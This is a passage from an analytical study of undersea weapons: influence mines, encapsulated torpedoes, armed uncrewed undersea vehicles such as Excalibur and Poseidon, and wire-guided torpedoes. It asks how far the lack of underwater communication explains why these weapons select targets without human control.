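| North Sea barrage, First World War | 72,911 | At least 12 | About 6,000 |
| Defensive fields in US waters, Second World War | About 20,000 | None known sunk | Not applicable |
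| Fields laid by US submarines, Second World War | 658 | 54 | 12 |
| Operation Starvation, 1945 | About 12,000 | 670 | 18 |

Better sensors explain only part of the difference between the North Sea and Japan. The bombers put their mines in busy harbours and narrow straits that Japanese ships had to use, while the barrage stretched across open sea to catch a modest number of German submarines. There were hardly any enemy ships to hit in American waters. Defensive minefields may also keep the enemy away, which a count of sunken ships does not measure.

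Traffic also affects how often a mine attacks the wrong vessel. The following example is invented, and its figures do not describe CAPTOR, Hammerhead or any other real weapon. Suppose a capsule's classifier correctly accepts 95% of the enemy submarines that pass and wrongly accepts 1% of all other vessels. In one month, 2 enemy submarines and 200 other vessels pass. If the capsule could fire every time, it would be expected to make

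2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct releases

200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong releases

Slightly more than half the releases would be wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time. The other vessels are so numerous that even a small error rate produces as many releases as the real targets do. In general,

share of releases that are correct = dT ÷ (dT + fN)

where T is the number of targets that pass, N is the number of other vessels, d is the proportion of targets that the classifier accepts, and f is the proportion of other vessels that it wrongly accepts. The next table changes one number at a time.

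| Change to the example | Correct releases | Wrong releases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| Classifier accepts every target | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Classifier wrongly accepts 0.1% instead of 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 20 other vessels pass instead of 200 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 2,000 other vessels pass instead of 200 | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| The war ends and no targets pass | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

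A tenfold improvement in rejecting other vessels has the same effect as a tenfold reduction in their number, because the formula multiplies f by N. The improvement might take years of research and hard-to-obtain recordings of ships, while the reduction might only require laying the mine somewhere else. If targets also became scarcer by the same proportion, however, the same share of releases would be wrong, although there would be fewer wrong releases each month.

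A real capsule has one torpedo, so only the first vessel it accepts as a target matters. If the vessels in the original example arrive in random order, there is about a 45% chance that it fires the torpedo at one that is not a target. The calculation also treats each passage as an independent trial, which is unrealistic. A ferry that sounds like a submarine may do so on every crossing, so a mine near its route could be almost certain to fire at it eventually.

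The teams clearing the Strait of Hormuz faced the same problem when they had to tell mines from rubbish and rocks. Of more than 200 suspicious objects, 11 were mines, so only about one alarm in twenty was correct. But the teams could send a diver or an underwater drone to check each object before anyone blew it up. Once a capsule has matched a sound to its library, the only further check is whatever the torpedo's own sonar can provide.

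This arithmetic makes CAPTOR's design easier to understand. The mine attacked only submerged targets, so surface ships were not at risk, and orders keeping friendly submarines away would have protected most other non-targets. In a wartime deep-water barrier, N might then consist of a few neutral submarines, and even a mediocre classifier would seldom attack the wrong vessel. In peacetime, allied submarines would return to the same water and Soviet ones would no longer be lawful targets, so every release would be a mistake even if the classifier were just as accurate. Without a communication link, only a timer or a recovery crew could prevent such a release.

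## Armed uncrewed undersea vehicles

A moored capsule such as CAPTOR or Hammerhead waits where its users put it. An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) can lay such a capsule or carry torpedoes itself, travel for weeks and return with its weapons unused. Its users therefore have to control where it goes as well as what it attacks. Most of the engineering so far has gone into getting the vehicle to its destination.

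### From SPURV to extra-large vehicles

Operators steered the first UUV, the Special Purpose Underwater Research Vehicle (SPURV), through an acoustic link. The University of Washington built it in the 1950s with US Navy money. According to Furgolle, it could dive to 3,000 metres and run for four hours, and the university collected ocean data with it until 1979. In the 1970s and 1980s the oil industry developed vehicles that a pilot controlled through a cable, for work on offshore fields too deep for divers.

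Underwater gliders, which appeared around 1990, travel without a pilot. A glider sinks or rises by making itself slightly heavier or lighter than the surrounding water, and its wings turn part of that movement into forward travel. It uses very little energy and follows a route people planned beforehand.

In 2004 the US Navy's master plan for UUVs listed nine missions, including anti-submarine warfare and "time critical strikes". More than twenty years later, Furgolle finds that navies still use UUVs mainly for surveillance and for dealing with mines. Today's XLUUVs belong to the plan's largest class, which started at about 10 tons. Ordinary ship cranes can lift only one or two tons, so an XLUUV usually launches from a pier or a specialised ship.

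### Navigation and drift

Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so it has to work out its position from its own movements. In an inertial navigation system, gyroscopes measure turns and accelerometers measure changes in speed. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speed to get the position. Errors accumulate in the same way. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, then after a short time t the position is wrong by

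½bt²

An acceleration error of 0.0001 metres per second squared, about a hundred-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after ten minutes. Over several hours, the position error from this source grows more slowly because of how gravity enters the calculation, but slow drift in the gyroscopes keeps adding to the total.

A vehicle close enough to the seabed can reduce the drift with Doppler sonar, which measures speed from the change in pitch of echoes off the bottom. Its position error then grows roughly in proportion to the distance travelled. If the measured speed is 0.1% too high and the heading is wrong by 0.05 degrees, after 1,000 kilometres the vehicle will be about 1 kilometre short of its calculated position and 0.9 kilometres to one side.

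In deep water the sonar may not reach the bottom. If the vehicle then relied only on its speed through the water, an unnoticed current of half a knot would carry it 12 nautical miles off course in a day.

The vehicle can correct its position by surfacing for a satellite fix or by measuring its distance from acoustic beacons at known locations. It can also compare the seabed or the local magnetic field with a stored map. Survey ships take years to collect the data for these maps, and Furgolle points out that states treat the data as sensitive and do not always share it. A navy may therefore be able to navigate precisely off its own coast but not off an enemy's, where it is more likely to want an armed vehicle.

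If a beacon sends a signal at an agreed moment, a vehicle can use the arrival time to calculate how far away the beacon is, but a clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second adds an error of 1.5 metres. ADS's *Autonomous submarine Excalibur delivered to Royal Navy* reports that the British XLUUV Excalibur went to sea with an experimental optical atomic clock, because conventional microwave clocks can drift over time. It was the first such clock to operate in an underwater vessel at sea.

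Any limit on the area in which a weapon may attack depends on how accurately the vehicle estimates its position. A commander may forbid a vehicle to fire within 5 nautical miles of a shipping lane, but a vehicle that has drifted 6 nautical miles from its estimated position could fire inside the lane while its log records a position outside the forbidden zone. As a safeguard, the software can estimate its position error and widen the forbidden zone to match. The area in which the vehicle may attack then shrinks until it gets a new position fix.

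### The energy budget

Most UUVs run on batteries, and speed drains them quickly. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Its computers, sensors and other equipment draw a steady supply as well, which engineers call the hotel load. The total power is

P = H + kv³

where H is the hotel load, v is the speed and k depends on the vehicle's size, shape and propeller. The endurance is the battery's energy divided by P, and the range is the endurance multiplied by v.

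The table applies this to a hypothetical vehicle with a 1,000-kilowatt-hour battery, a hotel load of 1 kilowatt, and a propulsion load of 4 kilowatts at 5 knots.

| Speed | Total power | Endurance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting on the seabed | 1 kW | 42 days | None |
| 2.5 knots | 1.5 kW | 28 days | 1,670 nautical miles |
| 5 knots | 5 kW | 8 days | 1,000 nautical miles |
| 10 knots | 33 kW | 30 hours | 300 nautical miles |

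Range is greatest when propulsion takes half as much power as the hotel load, which for this vehicle happens at 2.5 knots. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) gives the Guardian, a real fuel-cell design, a range of 5,000 kilometres and a submerged endurance of 45 days. If both figures describe the same voyage, its average speed is also 2.5 knots.

Furgolle puts the usual cruising speed of UUVs higher, at 5 to 10 knots, but even at that speed they are too slow to chase most ships. An armed UUV has to wait where targets are likely to pass, as a mine does, or carry a faster weapon.

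### Faults and reports

On a long mission, software has to handle breakdowns that a crew would otherwise repair. It monitors the battery, checks for leaks and compares sensor readings. If it finds a fault, it may switch to a backup, shorten the mission or head for a recovery point. If nothing else works, an unarmed vehicle can float to the surface and send a distress signal. On the American Dive-LD, one unit serves as an acoustic modem, a tracking transponder and an emergency beacon, according to Shephard's *DIVE-LD includes Sonardyne systems*.

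Surfacing and calling for help is risky for a vehicle carrying torpedoes, because others may reach it before its operator does. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American UUV close to the US ship operating it, and returned it a few days later. Indonesian fishermen have netted a glider that was probably Chinese. Furgolle expects navies to prevent such losses by fitting recovery or self-destruct devices, which would add to the cost. A self-destruct device also needs safeguards, since a false alarm could destroy a working vehicle or injure the people collecting it.

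Planners usually schedule times for the vehicle to surface and report. If it misses a report, its operators cannot tell whether it has sunk, been delayed or stayed down because a warship is overhead. The plan therefore has to specify what the vehicle will do with its weapons after a missed report. It could continue under its existing orders, or it could lose permission to fire until it makes contact again. Losing permission would be safer if the war had ended in the meantime, but it would also let an enemy disarm the vehicle by keeping ships above it.

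The vehicle can also report without surfacing. Strachan imagines an anti-submarine patrol in which a large vehicle detects a submarine and releases a smaller vehicle, which rises and sends a compressed report over the horizon. The companies Cellula Robotics and ecoSUB demonstrated this method in 2022. It keeps the large vehicle hidden but only sends data out, so the large vehicle would need another channel to receive permission to attack.

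Waiting for permission can also let a target move out of range. In half an hour, a ship at 15 knots would pull 5 nautical miles ahead of a vehicle following at 5 knots. That is farther than the published range of CAPTOR's torpedo.

### Finding the way and choosing the target

The word "autonomous" often refers only to navigation. A vehicle that avoids rocks, adjusts its route for currents and returns on time may be unable to choose a target, or may carry no weapon. Conversely, a CAPTOR mine could choose a target but could not move.

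Furgolle concludes that undersea drones' autonomy is in practice "limited principally to remotely operated or supervised systems". Their processors can recognise objects on sonar and send short text messages about them by acoustic modem, but most vehicles remain largely pre-programmed and react automatically within set limits. A person cannot watch a glider continuously while it is submerged, so supervising one means planning its route and checking on it at intervals.

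The study leaves out torpedoes. Furgolle acknowledges that a guided torpedo meets the definition of a drone but reserves the word for vehicles meant for reuse. The finding therefore does not cover the weapons an armed UUV would carry, which have selected targets by themselves for decades.

Furgolle defines full autonomy as the ability of vehicles to carry out complex missions as well as a human crew and to work together as a force. An autonomous attack requires much less. A pre-programmed XLUUV could travel to an assigned area, listen for a stored target signature and release a homing torpedo at anything that matched it. It would in effect be a CAPTOR mine that could change position. Strachan imagines a similar use, with Marines on a remote island sending armed vehicles into a strait to attack enemy ships autonomously.

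### Excalibur fires a torpedo

On 13 September 2026 the uncrewed British submarine XV Excalibur fired an American heavyweight torpedo on a test range near Kyle of Lochalsh, in northwest Scotland. Excalibur is an experimental XLUUV built by MSubs in Plymouth. It is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. The Royal Navy received it in December 2025, according to Barton's *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*. Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* lists its endurance as more than 30 days.

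The weapon was an inert exercise version of the Mark 48, although British officials called the event a "live firing". The trial, called Project Broadsword and Trial Iron, was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rafidiarimanda (2026) reports in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* that the US Department of the Navy approved Broadsword in February, only seven months before the firing.

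Engineers were testing whether an American torpedo would work in a British uncrewed vehicle. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) describes the mechanical, electrical and software integration. Generally, the vehicle has to hold the torpedo securely, release it cleanly, and supply it with power and exchange data with it before launch. On a crewed submarine, the weapons officer sets the search area and other limits. An uncrewed vehicle needs software to load those settings, whether a person chose them that day or weeks earlier.

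Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* identifies the torpedo as the Mod 4, while Rafidiarimanda cites a report that it was the more recent Mod 7.

Shephard also reports that Excalibur carried a specialist management system "to fire and control" the torpedo. That system could have carried out an order from a person nearby or run a stored firing sequence at a set time. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes the integration work but does not identify who gave the firing command or what link carried it. A short link would have been easy to arrange on a test range with support staff close by, so even a firing by direct human command would reveal little about how the navy would control the vehicle off an enemy coast.

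The Royal Navy had already tried controlling Excalibur from a distance. During the Talisman Sabre exercise in August 2025, operators in Australia communicated with the vehicle while it was submerged in British waters, according to the Royal Navy (2025). Army Recognition puts the distance at more than 10,000 miles. Satellites and cables can easily cover almost all of that, but the last stretch through the water is difficult.

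A Mark 48 torpedo can trail a guidance wire, but if an uncrewed vehicle launched it, nobody aboard could send commands through the wire. Someone ashore could redirect the torpedo only if the vehicle kept a working communication link throughout the attack. Without that link, the wire would connect the torpedo only to the vehicle's computer, which might have better sonar than the torpedo but could not supply a human decision.

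Project CUTLASS is to continue the work with Dive-XL, a large vehicle from the American defence company Anduril. According to Naval Today, the next subjects are further payload integration, "command and control architectures" and ways of using the weapon in combat. The partners proved that the vehicle could launch a torpedo before they tested how it would be commanded in action. Engineers normally work in this order, but it leaves the most important question about human control for the next project.

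Excalibur's firing was a first for Britain and the United States, but perhaps not for the world. Furgolle cites a November 2025 report that Indonesia had tested a torpedo from its autonomous submarine, the KSOT.

### Other large vehicles

Manufacturers and navies publish the sizes and ranges of their vehicles more readily than details of how they are controlled. The figures in the table are mostly companies' claims or outside estimates. Those for Dive-XL come from Glitchwire's *Anduril maritime autonomy stack wants to reshape undersea warfare*, a weak source. *Anduril unveils ‘Copperhead’ line of autonomous underwater vehicles* (Albon, 2025) describes Copperhead-M, a munition that Dive-XL can carry. The range for the US Navy's Orca is what Boeing advertised for its prototype, Echo Voyager.

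| Vehicle | Size | Range or endurance | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur (UK) | 12 m, 19 tonnes | More than 30 days | Has fired one exercise Mark 48 |
| Orca (US) | About 26 m with its payload section | 6,500 nautical miles | Payload section about 10 m long |
| Dive-XL (US) | Not given | More than 2,000 nautical miles | 11.4 cubic metres, enough for dozens of small Copperhead-Ms |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 3 tons, but doubtful | Not given | Intended for surveillance and anti-submarine warfare |
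| Copperhead-M (US) | Two sizes | Not given | Is itself a torpedo-like munition |
| AJX002 (China) | About 20 m | Not given | Not given |

The weight Furgolle gives for Ghost Shark is far below the study's own threshold of about 10 tons for the largest class, so the figure may be for a smaller Anduril vehicle. Australia plans to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks.

A vehicle's power source affects how often people can communicate with it. Orca has a diesel generator and must come near the surface to recharge, so it can regularly raise an antenna and receive orders. Dive-XL is all-electric, and its makers advertise that it can complete its journey without surfacing. Staying submerged makes it harder to detect, but it then has no such chance to receive orders unless the mission plan includes trips to the surface.

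Copperhead-M adds another step between the person and the target. A Dive-XL could release dozens of the munitions, each of which would then have only acoustic contact with the vehicle, or none. Anduril says that a fleet of such vehicles could "control ocean areas". Albon's report does not specify who would approve a launch or whether anyone could stop a munition afterwards. The company's description is compatible with a person approving each shot or approving a whole area once.

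China's large vehicles are the hardest to assess because most of the evidence comes from parades, trade shows and satellite images. Furgolle describes one with torpedo tubes, revealed in 2023, and interprets the tubes as a sign of an attack role. The study gives its length as over 40 metres, but the article cited for that figure is about two vehicles that China moved to the South China Sea in 2025, so the tubes and the length may belong to different types.

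A vehicle with torpedo tubes could attack, but the tubes don't show who would decide to do so. China is developing a surveillance network in the South China Sea that it calls the Underwater Great Wall, parts of which appear to use hydrophones connected to shore by optical fibre. A vehicle close to such a network might be able to exchange messages with headquarters by acoustic modem, but a vehicle on the far side of the Pacific could not.

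### The reported strike at Novorossiysk

In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said that Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the attack had damaged any vessel. Rafidiarimanda treats the strike as fact and links to an article that calls it the first attack by a UUV. The claim that the attack succeeded still rests mainly on Ukraine's account, and the extent of any damage is uncertain.

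Less is known about how the drone was controlled than about the damage. Even if the attack happened as Ukraine described it, the drone need not have selected its own target. A submarine at a pier stays in one place, so people could have found it beforehand and programmed its position. The drone would then have had to navigate past the harbour's defences to that position. Operators may also have steered it for part of the way through an antenna at the surface.

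A pre-programmed attack of this kind could still have hit the wrong vessel. If the submarine had sailed and a rescue ship had taken its berth, a drone heading for a stored position would have hit the rescue ship.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, out of contact for the whole voyage. It is about 22 metres long, and people describe it as both a torpedo and a drone. It apparently runs on a small reactor cooled by liquid metal. Furgolle thinks Russia probably designed the reactor for short use, which would suit a single run to a target better than months of waiting at sea.

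President Vladimir Putin claimed in October 2025 that Russia had tested Poseidon under nuclear power, and Furgolle lists the weapon as recently declared operational. If the test took place as Putin described it, the reactor can drive the vehicle, but this would not show that Poseidon can navigate thousands of kilometres to a particular harbour or that its warhead would work on arrival. The declaration that Poseidon is operational adds no technical evidence, and Russia has an interest in its enemies believing it.

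Poseidon's speed matters for control, and estimates of it vary. A voyage of 4,000 nautical miles would take 80 hours at an assumed 50 knots and more than eight days at 20 knots. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour, which leaves a government little time to change its mind, but the two sides could agree a ceasefire during Poseidon's voyage.

Russia could reduce that danger by programming the vehicle to wait for a final coded message before detonating. The message would have to reach it near an enemy coast, perhaps after the transmitters at home had been lost. Russia would have to decide what the vehicle should do if no message arrived, as the United States and Britain did for their missile submarines. A British captain can look for evidence that Britain still exists, but writing a program to do the same from the bottom of the Atlantic would be very difficult.

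### Lanternfish

The Lanternfish exercise in the summer of 2026 kept a person between detection and attack. It lasted six weeks and took place in Virginia, Washington and the waters off southwestern Australia, according to the Royal Navy (2026). The three AUKUS navies practised protecting seabed infrastructure, and the British team brought a small remotely operated vehicle to locate mines.

In one series of tests, an uncrewed vehicle playing the intruder moved through a channel. A sonar on the seabed detected it and passed its track to Seabed Sentry, an underwater sensor station made by Anduril. Software added the track to a common picture and sent it to the US Navy's command system. Seconds later, an operator saw it on a screen and could act. This account is from an Anduril press release published in Seapower Magazine as *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*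 (2026).

The system alerted the operator automatically but left the response to them, so it could detect, classify and report vehicles without being an autonomous weapon. Anduril says the sensors consistently detected and classified medium and large vehicles, but its release gives no false alarm rate. That rate would matter in a busy harbour, where an operator who sees many false tracks may start to approve or dismiss them without much thought.

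The arrangement worked because the defenders controlled the area and could install the network in advance. An XLUUV waiting outside a foreign port could not count on having such a network.

Yet in its release Anduril also argues for automation in harbours, where the defenders already have a link to the operator. The company contends that small underwater drones call for responses "at machine speed", rather than "a series of undersea defenses built around humans".

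## Wire guidance and whether the missing link caused the autonomy

Anduril argues for automating harbour defences, where operators have a working link. This fits poorly with the usual explanation of undersea autonomy, that navies gave up control of their weapons because they could not communicate with them underwater. Evidence could refute that explanation, because it implies that navies would have kept operators in control if communication had been possible after release.

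The claim that torpedoes became autonomous because they lacked a communication link would be in doubt if a navy had a working link and still let the weapon find its own target, or if it rejected a link it could have had. The claim would also be weaker if airborne weapons, which can use radio, had developed in the same way. It may also explain only part of the autonomy. A torpedo's ability to find a target by itself and the launching crew's inability to call it off usually go together, but they could have different causes.

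Wire-guided torpedoes provide the best test, because navies have had a good link to them for decades.

### How wire guidance works

The idea of steering a torpedo by cable is older than the torpedo that runs by itself. Jolie traces Whitehead's invention to an Austrian artillery officer's plan for a small explosive boat steered from a distance by cables. Giovanni Luppis, an Austrian naval captain, had a clockwork model built, was dissatisfied with it and took it to Whitehead in 1864. Whitehead dropped the cables, but early cables were clumsy, so his choice does not prove that navies would have rejected a good one.

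The US Navy returned to the idea in 1956, when it converted about 120 homing torpedoes into the wire-guided Mark 39 to gain experience. A wire-guided version of the Mark 37 followed around 1962. In 1978 the Navy still had versions with and without a wire in service, and by then it also had the Mark 48. The table compares the Mark 48 with the French F21, using figures from the Royal Australian Navy and from manufacturer Naval Group's *F21* page.

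| | Mark 48 | F21 |
|---|---|---|
| First deliveries | 1972 | November 2019 |
| Link | Copper wire, with optical fibre to follow | Optical fibre |
| Published range | 8 km | 50 km |
| Published speed | 28 knots | 50 knots or more |

The Mark 48's published range is surely a minimum, since the smaller Mark 37 could already run 21 kilometres at 17 knots, according to NavWeaps. The German SeaHake mod4 ER torpedo ran more than 140 kilometres in a test in March 2012, according to Marine Link's *Atlas Elektronik* (2012). Popular Science's later *This new 1.2-ton torpedo can hit a target 31 miles away* must therefore be wrong to credit the F21 with twice the range of any other torpedo.

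The wire unwinds from two coils, one inside the torpedo and one at the submarine. Each coil feeds out wire at the speed of the vehicle carrying it, so the wire between them lies almost still in the water. If all the wire were on the submarine, the torpedo would have to drag kilometres of it and would soon snap it. According to NAVSEA, the Mark 48's dispenser also has a flexible hose to protect the wire.

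An F21 takes 32 minutes to travel 50 kilometres at 50 knots. The torpedo's coil has to hold 50 kilometres of fibre for that run, plus some for turns or a second attack. In the same 32 minutes, the submarine's movement uses 5 kilometres of fibre from the submarine's coil at 5 knots, or 15 kilometres at 15 knots.

The wire carries orders to the torpedo and sonar data back to the submarine. The first Mark 48s apparently only received orders. The Mod 3 version of 1977 added a return channel from the torpedo's sonar to the submarine's fire-control system, according to the Naval Undersea Museum. On the F21, the operator can see and hear what the torpedo's sonar picks up.

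A crew may not need the wire at all. Nuclear Companion's *Mark 48 Torpedo* explains that the torpedo starts on a gyroscope course, which a technician overrides only if the target's position or movement changes. The torpedo travels at high speed at first, when its own noise drowns out much of what its sonar could detect, and slows down once it is close enough to home in on the target. The wire is therefore most useful while the torpedo can detect little for itself. It also protects against decoys, most of which do not work while the submarine is in control, according to The Tides of History's *Advanced Capabilities* (2024).

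If the wire breaks, both torpedoes continue the attack. The Mark 48 follows its last order, while Naval Group says the F21 can resume the course and depth programmed at the start. If a crew had steered a torpedo away from a fishing boat just before the wire broke, one that followed its last order would continue away from the boat, but one that returned to its original course might head back towards it. Naval Group does not explain how the F21 would handle this. Popular Science reports that the F21 can recognise a civilian ship among enemy vessels, but gives no error rate.

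### Why wired torpedoes still home

The Mark 48 and F21 torpedoes have both wire guidance and homing. Even with the wire, crews normally leave the end of the attack to the torpedo's own sonar, so the lack of a link was probably not the only reason navies adopted homing.

Even with a perfect link, a submarine's crew would do better to let a torpedo home by itself over the last part of its run. According to the National Research Council, a submarine's high-frequency sonar resolves detail about ten times as finely as a torpedo's. But a sonar beam spreads with distance, so the torpedo has the sharper picture once it is about ten times closer to the target than the submarine is. For a target 10 kilometres from the submarine, that is the last kilometre, which a torpedo at 50 knots covers in 39 seconds.

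With a fast enough link, the crew could still take part in homing by viewing the torpedo's sonar picture and choosing a contact, leaving only the steering to the torpedo. In 2000 the council proposed showing the torpedo's view on the submarine's displays and processing the torpedo's sonar data on the submarine's computers. It noted that the Navy expected to replace the copper wire with fibre but had no plans to use the extra capacity.

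The fibre is now close to service. L3Harris (2025) announced that its cable for the Mark 48 Mod 8 was ready for manufacture, and Seapower's *L3Harris Technology Enhances US Torpedo Capability* gives 2029 as the start of the upgrades. The company promises that the link will leave enemy ships "with less time to react and no room to evade", and does not mention calling off an attack. When the Royal Navy (2024) tested its own fibre-guided torpedo, the Spearfish Mod 1, one aim was to ensure command and control over the weapon, but the stated purpose of the fibre was still to make it more accurate and lethal.

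A link can even reduce what people decide before launch. The council described firing a torpedo from well beyond the range at which it could find the target on its own, knowing only roughly where the target was, and using the submarine's sonar to locate the target after launch. NAVSEA advertises the wire as part of an "instant attack with minimal target solution". A crew that expects to correct its aim later will have set less careful limits at the start, so if the wire breaks early, the torpedo may search the wrong patch of sea.

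The US Navy made the opposite choice with the Mark 45, a wire-guided torpedo with a nuclear warhead that went into quantity production around 1960. It had no homing system. The crew steered it and detonated its warhead by signals through the wire, because the Navy wanted positive control over a nuclear explosion. If the wire broke, the torpedo could not complete its attack. The Navy accepted this dependence on the wire for the sake of control, but the choice was easier than it would have been for a conventional torpedo, because a nuclear explosion can destroy a submarine without the torpedo getting close.

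### What the wire costs

A submarine guiding a torpedo by wire has to avoid high speed and sharp turns, which could snap the wire or pull it into the propeller. This is a serious restriction just after firing, when the enemy may have heard the launch and fired back. The wire also runs out through the torpedo tube, so the crew cannot reload that tube until they cut the wire. Guiding two torpedoes at once occupies half of a Los Angeles-class submarine's four tubes.

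USS Charlotte, which sank the IRIS Dena in March 2026, belongs to that class. US officials told CBS News that it fired two Mark 48s and that the first missed, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. Navy’s USS Charlotte Los Angeles-class Submarine Sank Iranian Warship*. The Tides of History asks whether the crew used wire guidance, and whether a wire broke or someone cut it. The Navy has not said, so the most recent torpedo attack provides little evidence about the value of the link.

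According to *'Quiet Death'* (2026), the sinking was only the second of an enemy vessel by a nuclear-powered attack submarine in combat, and the first of these with a guided torpedo. In the earlier attack, in 1982, the British submarine HMS Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano with straight-running torpedoes of a type dating from 1927. Conqueror also carried the wire-guided Tigerfish, but its captain preferred the older weapon for its heavier warhead and better reliability. He did not need to correct the torpedo's course against a large ship at short range.

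In the same war, the Argentine submarine San Luis had a fire-control system that could guide three torpedoes at once. It broke down after eight days at sea, and the crew could then guide only one torpedo at a time, by hand, according to The National Interest's *How the Falklands War (Thanks to a Stealthy Submarine) Could Have Gone*. No Argentine torpedo sank a British ship. The faulty equipment cannot fully explain this, but the episode shows how much wire guidance depends on the submarine's crew and equipment.

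Navies have kept wire guidance on heavy torpedoes despite these drawbacks, partly because a crew can steer for as long as it is safe, then cut the wire and leave. The torpedo can finish the attack alone.

### Why light torpedoes usually have no wire

Wire guidance was a much worse trade-off for the light torpedoes that aircraft drop on submarines. Jolie reports that in 1950 the US Navy set a maximum weight of 350 pounds (159 kilograms) for a new one, so that helicopters and airships could carry it. It also had to be cheap, because protecting convoys might take large numbers. By NavWeaps' figures, the wire-guided Mark 37 was 66 centimetres longer and about 118 kilograms heavier than the version without a wire. A light torpedo has a shorter run and would need less equipment, but adding 118 kilograms would have used about three-quarters of the weight allowance.

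An aeroplane also moves too fast for wire guidance. At 200 knots it would unspool nearly 50 kilometres of wire during an eight-minute torpedo run, unless it circled the drop point, which could tangle the wire. Popular Science states that torpedoes dropped by aircraft cannot be wire-guided.

It is less obvious that a wire would be impractical for a hovering helicopter, which stays in one place and may already have a sonar hanging in the water on a cable. The US Navy modified the Mark 46 so that a single helicopter could find a submarine and attack it while hovering, but the new circuits only gave the crew a wider choice of initial course. After that, the crew could not steer the torpedo. Sweden fitted wires to light torpedoes for its ships and submarines, so a torpedo's small size does not rule out a link.

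More likely, a wire would have added little to the chance of a hit. An aircraft can drop its torpedo close to the submarine, where the torpedo's sonar can soon locate the target better than the aircraft can. Navies bought a link for weapons that had to travel far before they could detect the target, and usually did without one for weapons that didn't. This pattern suggests that they valued the wire mainly for accuracy. If they had valued the ability to recall a weapon for its own sake, they would have had reason to look harder for a way to stop light torpedoes too, perhaps with an air-dropped buoy that could relay the command as a coded sound.

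### Aim, concealment, escape and cost

Several other motives could have produced autonomous weapons even if radio worked under water. The oldest is the need to correct for a target that turns. During the F21's 32-minute run, a ship at 20 knots could move 20 kilometres in any direction. A link can remove most of that uncertainty, but homing is better at correcting the last few hundred metres of error. That advantage explains why homing was invented, even without the limits on communication.

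Concealment is a much weaker reason to avoid communicating with torpedoes than with mines and uncrewed vehicles, which would have to use sound or raise an antenna. A torpedo's guidance wire gives off no signal that an enemy could intercept, and it can even help the submarine hide. The National Research Council suggested that the torpedo could send out sonar pulses while the submarine listened silently for the echoes, so that only the torpedo would reveal its position.

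The wish to escape after firing is harder to separate from the missing link. A submarine has to choose between steering its torpedo and getting away only because a wire connects them. With a perfect underwater radio, the crew could do both, although they might have little attention to spare for the torpedo while under attack. Escape is therefore a separate reason for homing, but it conflicts with control largely because radio works so poorly underwater.

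For mines, the obvious rival explanation is the cost of having someone watch them for months. How well it holds up depends on the kind of mine. If one person could watch 15 weapons, and keeping one post occupied day and night took five people, the line of 75 CAPTOR capsules in the earlier example would need 25 operators, few compared with a submarine's crew. The 12,000 mines of Operation Starvation would have needed 4,000. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that staffing was a real obstacle for large numbers of cheap mines and a minor one for a few expensive capsules. For the capsules, the link itself would have cost more than the operators.

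Navies did not consistently use a link where one was possible. Armed forces defended harbours with cable-controlled mines and paid people to operate them. Yet the United States laid about 20,000 mines in defensive fields in its own waters during the Second World War, most of them presumably without an operator. In 2000 the National Research Council listed remotely controlled mines among several useful ideas that the Navy was not turning into weapons. By then an acoustic signal could have switched off a minefield, so physics was no longer the main obstacle to that limited form of control.

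### Missiles, where radio works

The comparison with missiles weakens the claim that the missing link caused the autonomy. In 1956, the US Navy began converting torpedoes to wire guidance and put the Sidewinder air-to-air missile into service. The Sidewinder steered towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, and the pilot who fired it could not redirect it after launch. Radio could easily have reached it, but the flight lasted well under a minute, and a receiver would have added weight and cost for little gain in accuracy.

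Other missiles kept the launcher involved for longer. The ship defences that the National Research Council described use semiactive guidance, in which a radar on the ship illuminates the target and the missile steers by the reflection. The crew can stop guiding the missile by switching off the radar, but that radar is busy until the attack is over. The Phoenix missile, which entered service on the F-14 fighter in 1974, reduced this problem by using its own radar for the last part of its flight. An F-14 could launch six Phoenixes at six different targets, according to Navy Advancement's *Phoenix Air-to-Air Missile*. Autonomy at the end of the flight freed equipment on the launcher, much as cutting a wire frees a torpedo tube.

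But radio did keep people in control of some weapons, such as the one that the drone crew near Shaddadi diverted in flight. In the air, then, armed forces had a choice, and they kept the ability to intervene in some weapons while leaving it out of others. (Radio also has its own weakness, and L3Harris' *Unjammable Lifeline* (2026) offers fibre tethers like the torpedo's for drones that an enemy might jam.)

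### How much the missing link explains

The table gives a judgment for each family of weapon. It separates the weapon's ability to find or choose a target from people's inability to stop it, because the evidence for the two is very different.

| Weapon | Finding or choosing a target | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy torpedoes | Explains little; they home even with a wire | Explains nearly all of it, since recall ends when the wire does |
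| Light torpedoes dropped from aircraft | Explains little | Explains part; a link offered few extra hits for its weight and cost |
| Influence mines | Explains part; numbers and cost also mattered | Explains most of it far from shore, less where a cable or sound could reach |
| Encapsulated torpedoes | Explains much of the decision to release, little of the homing | Explains most of it |
| Armed uncrewed vehicles | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

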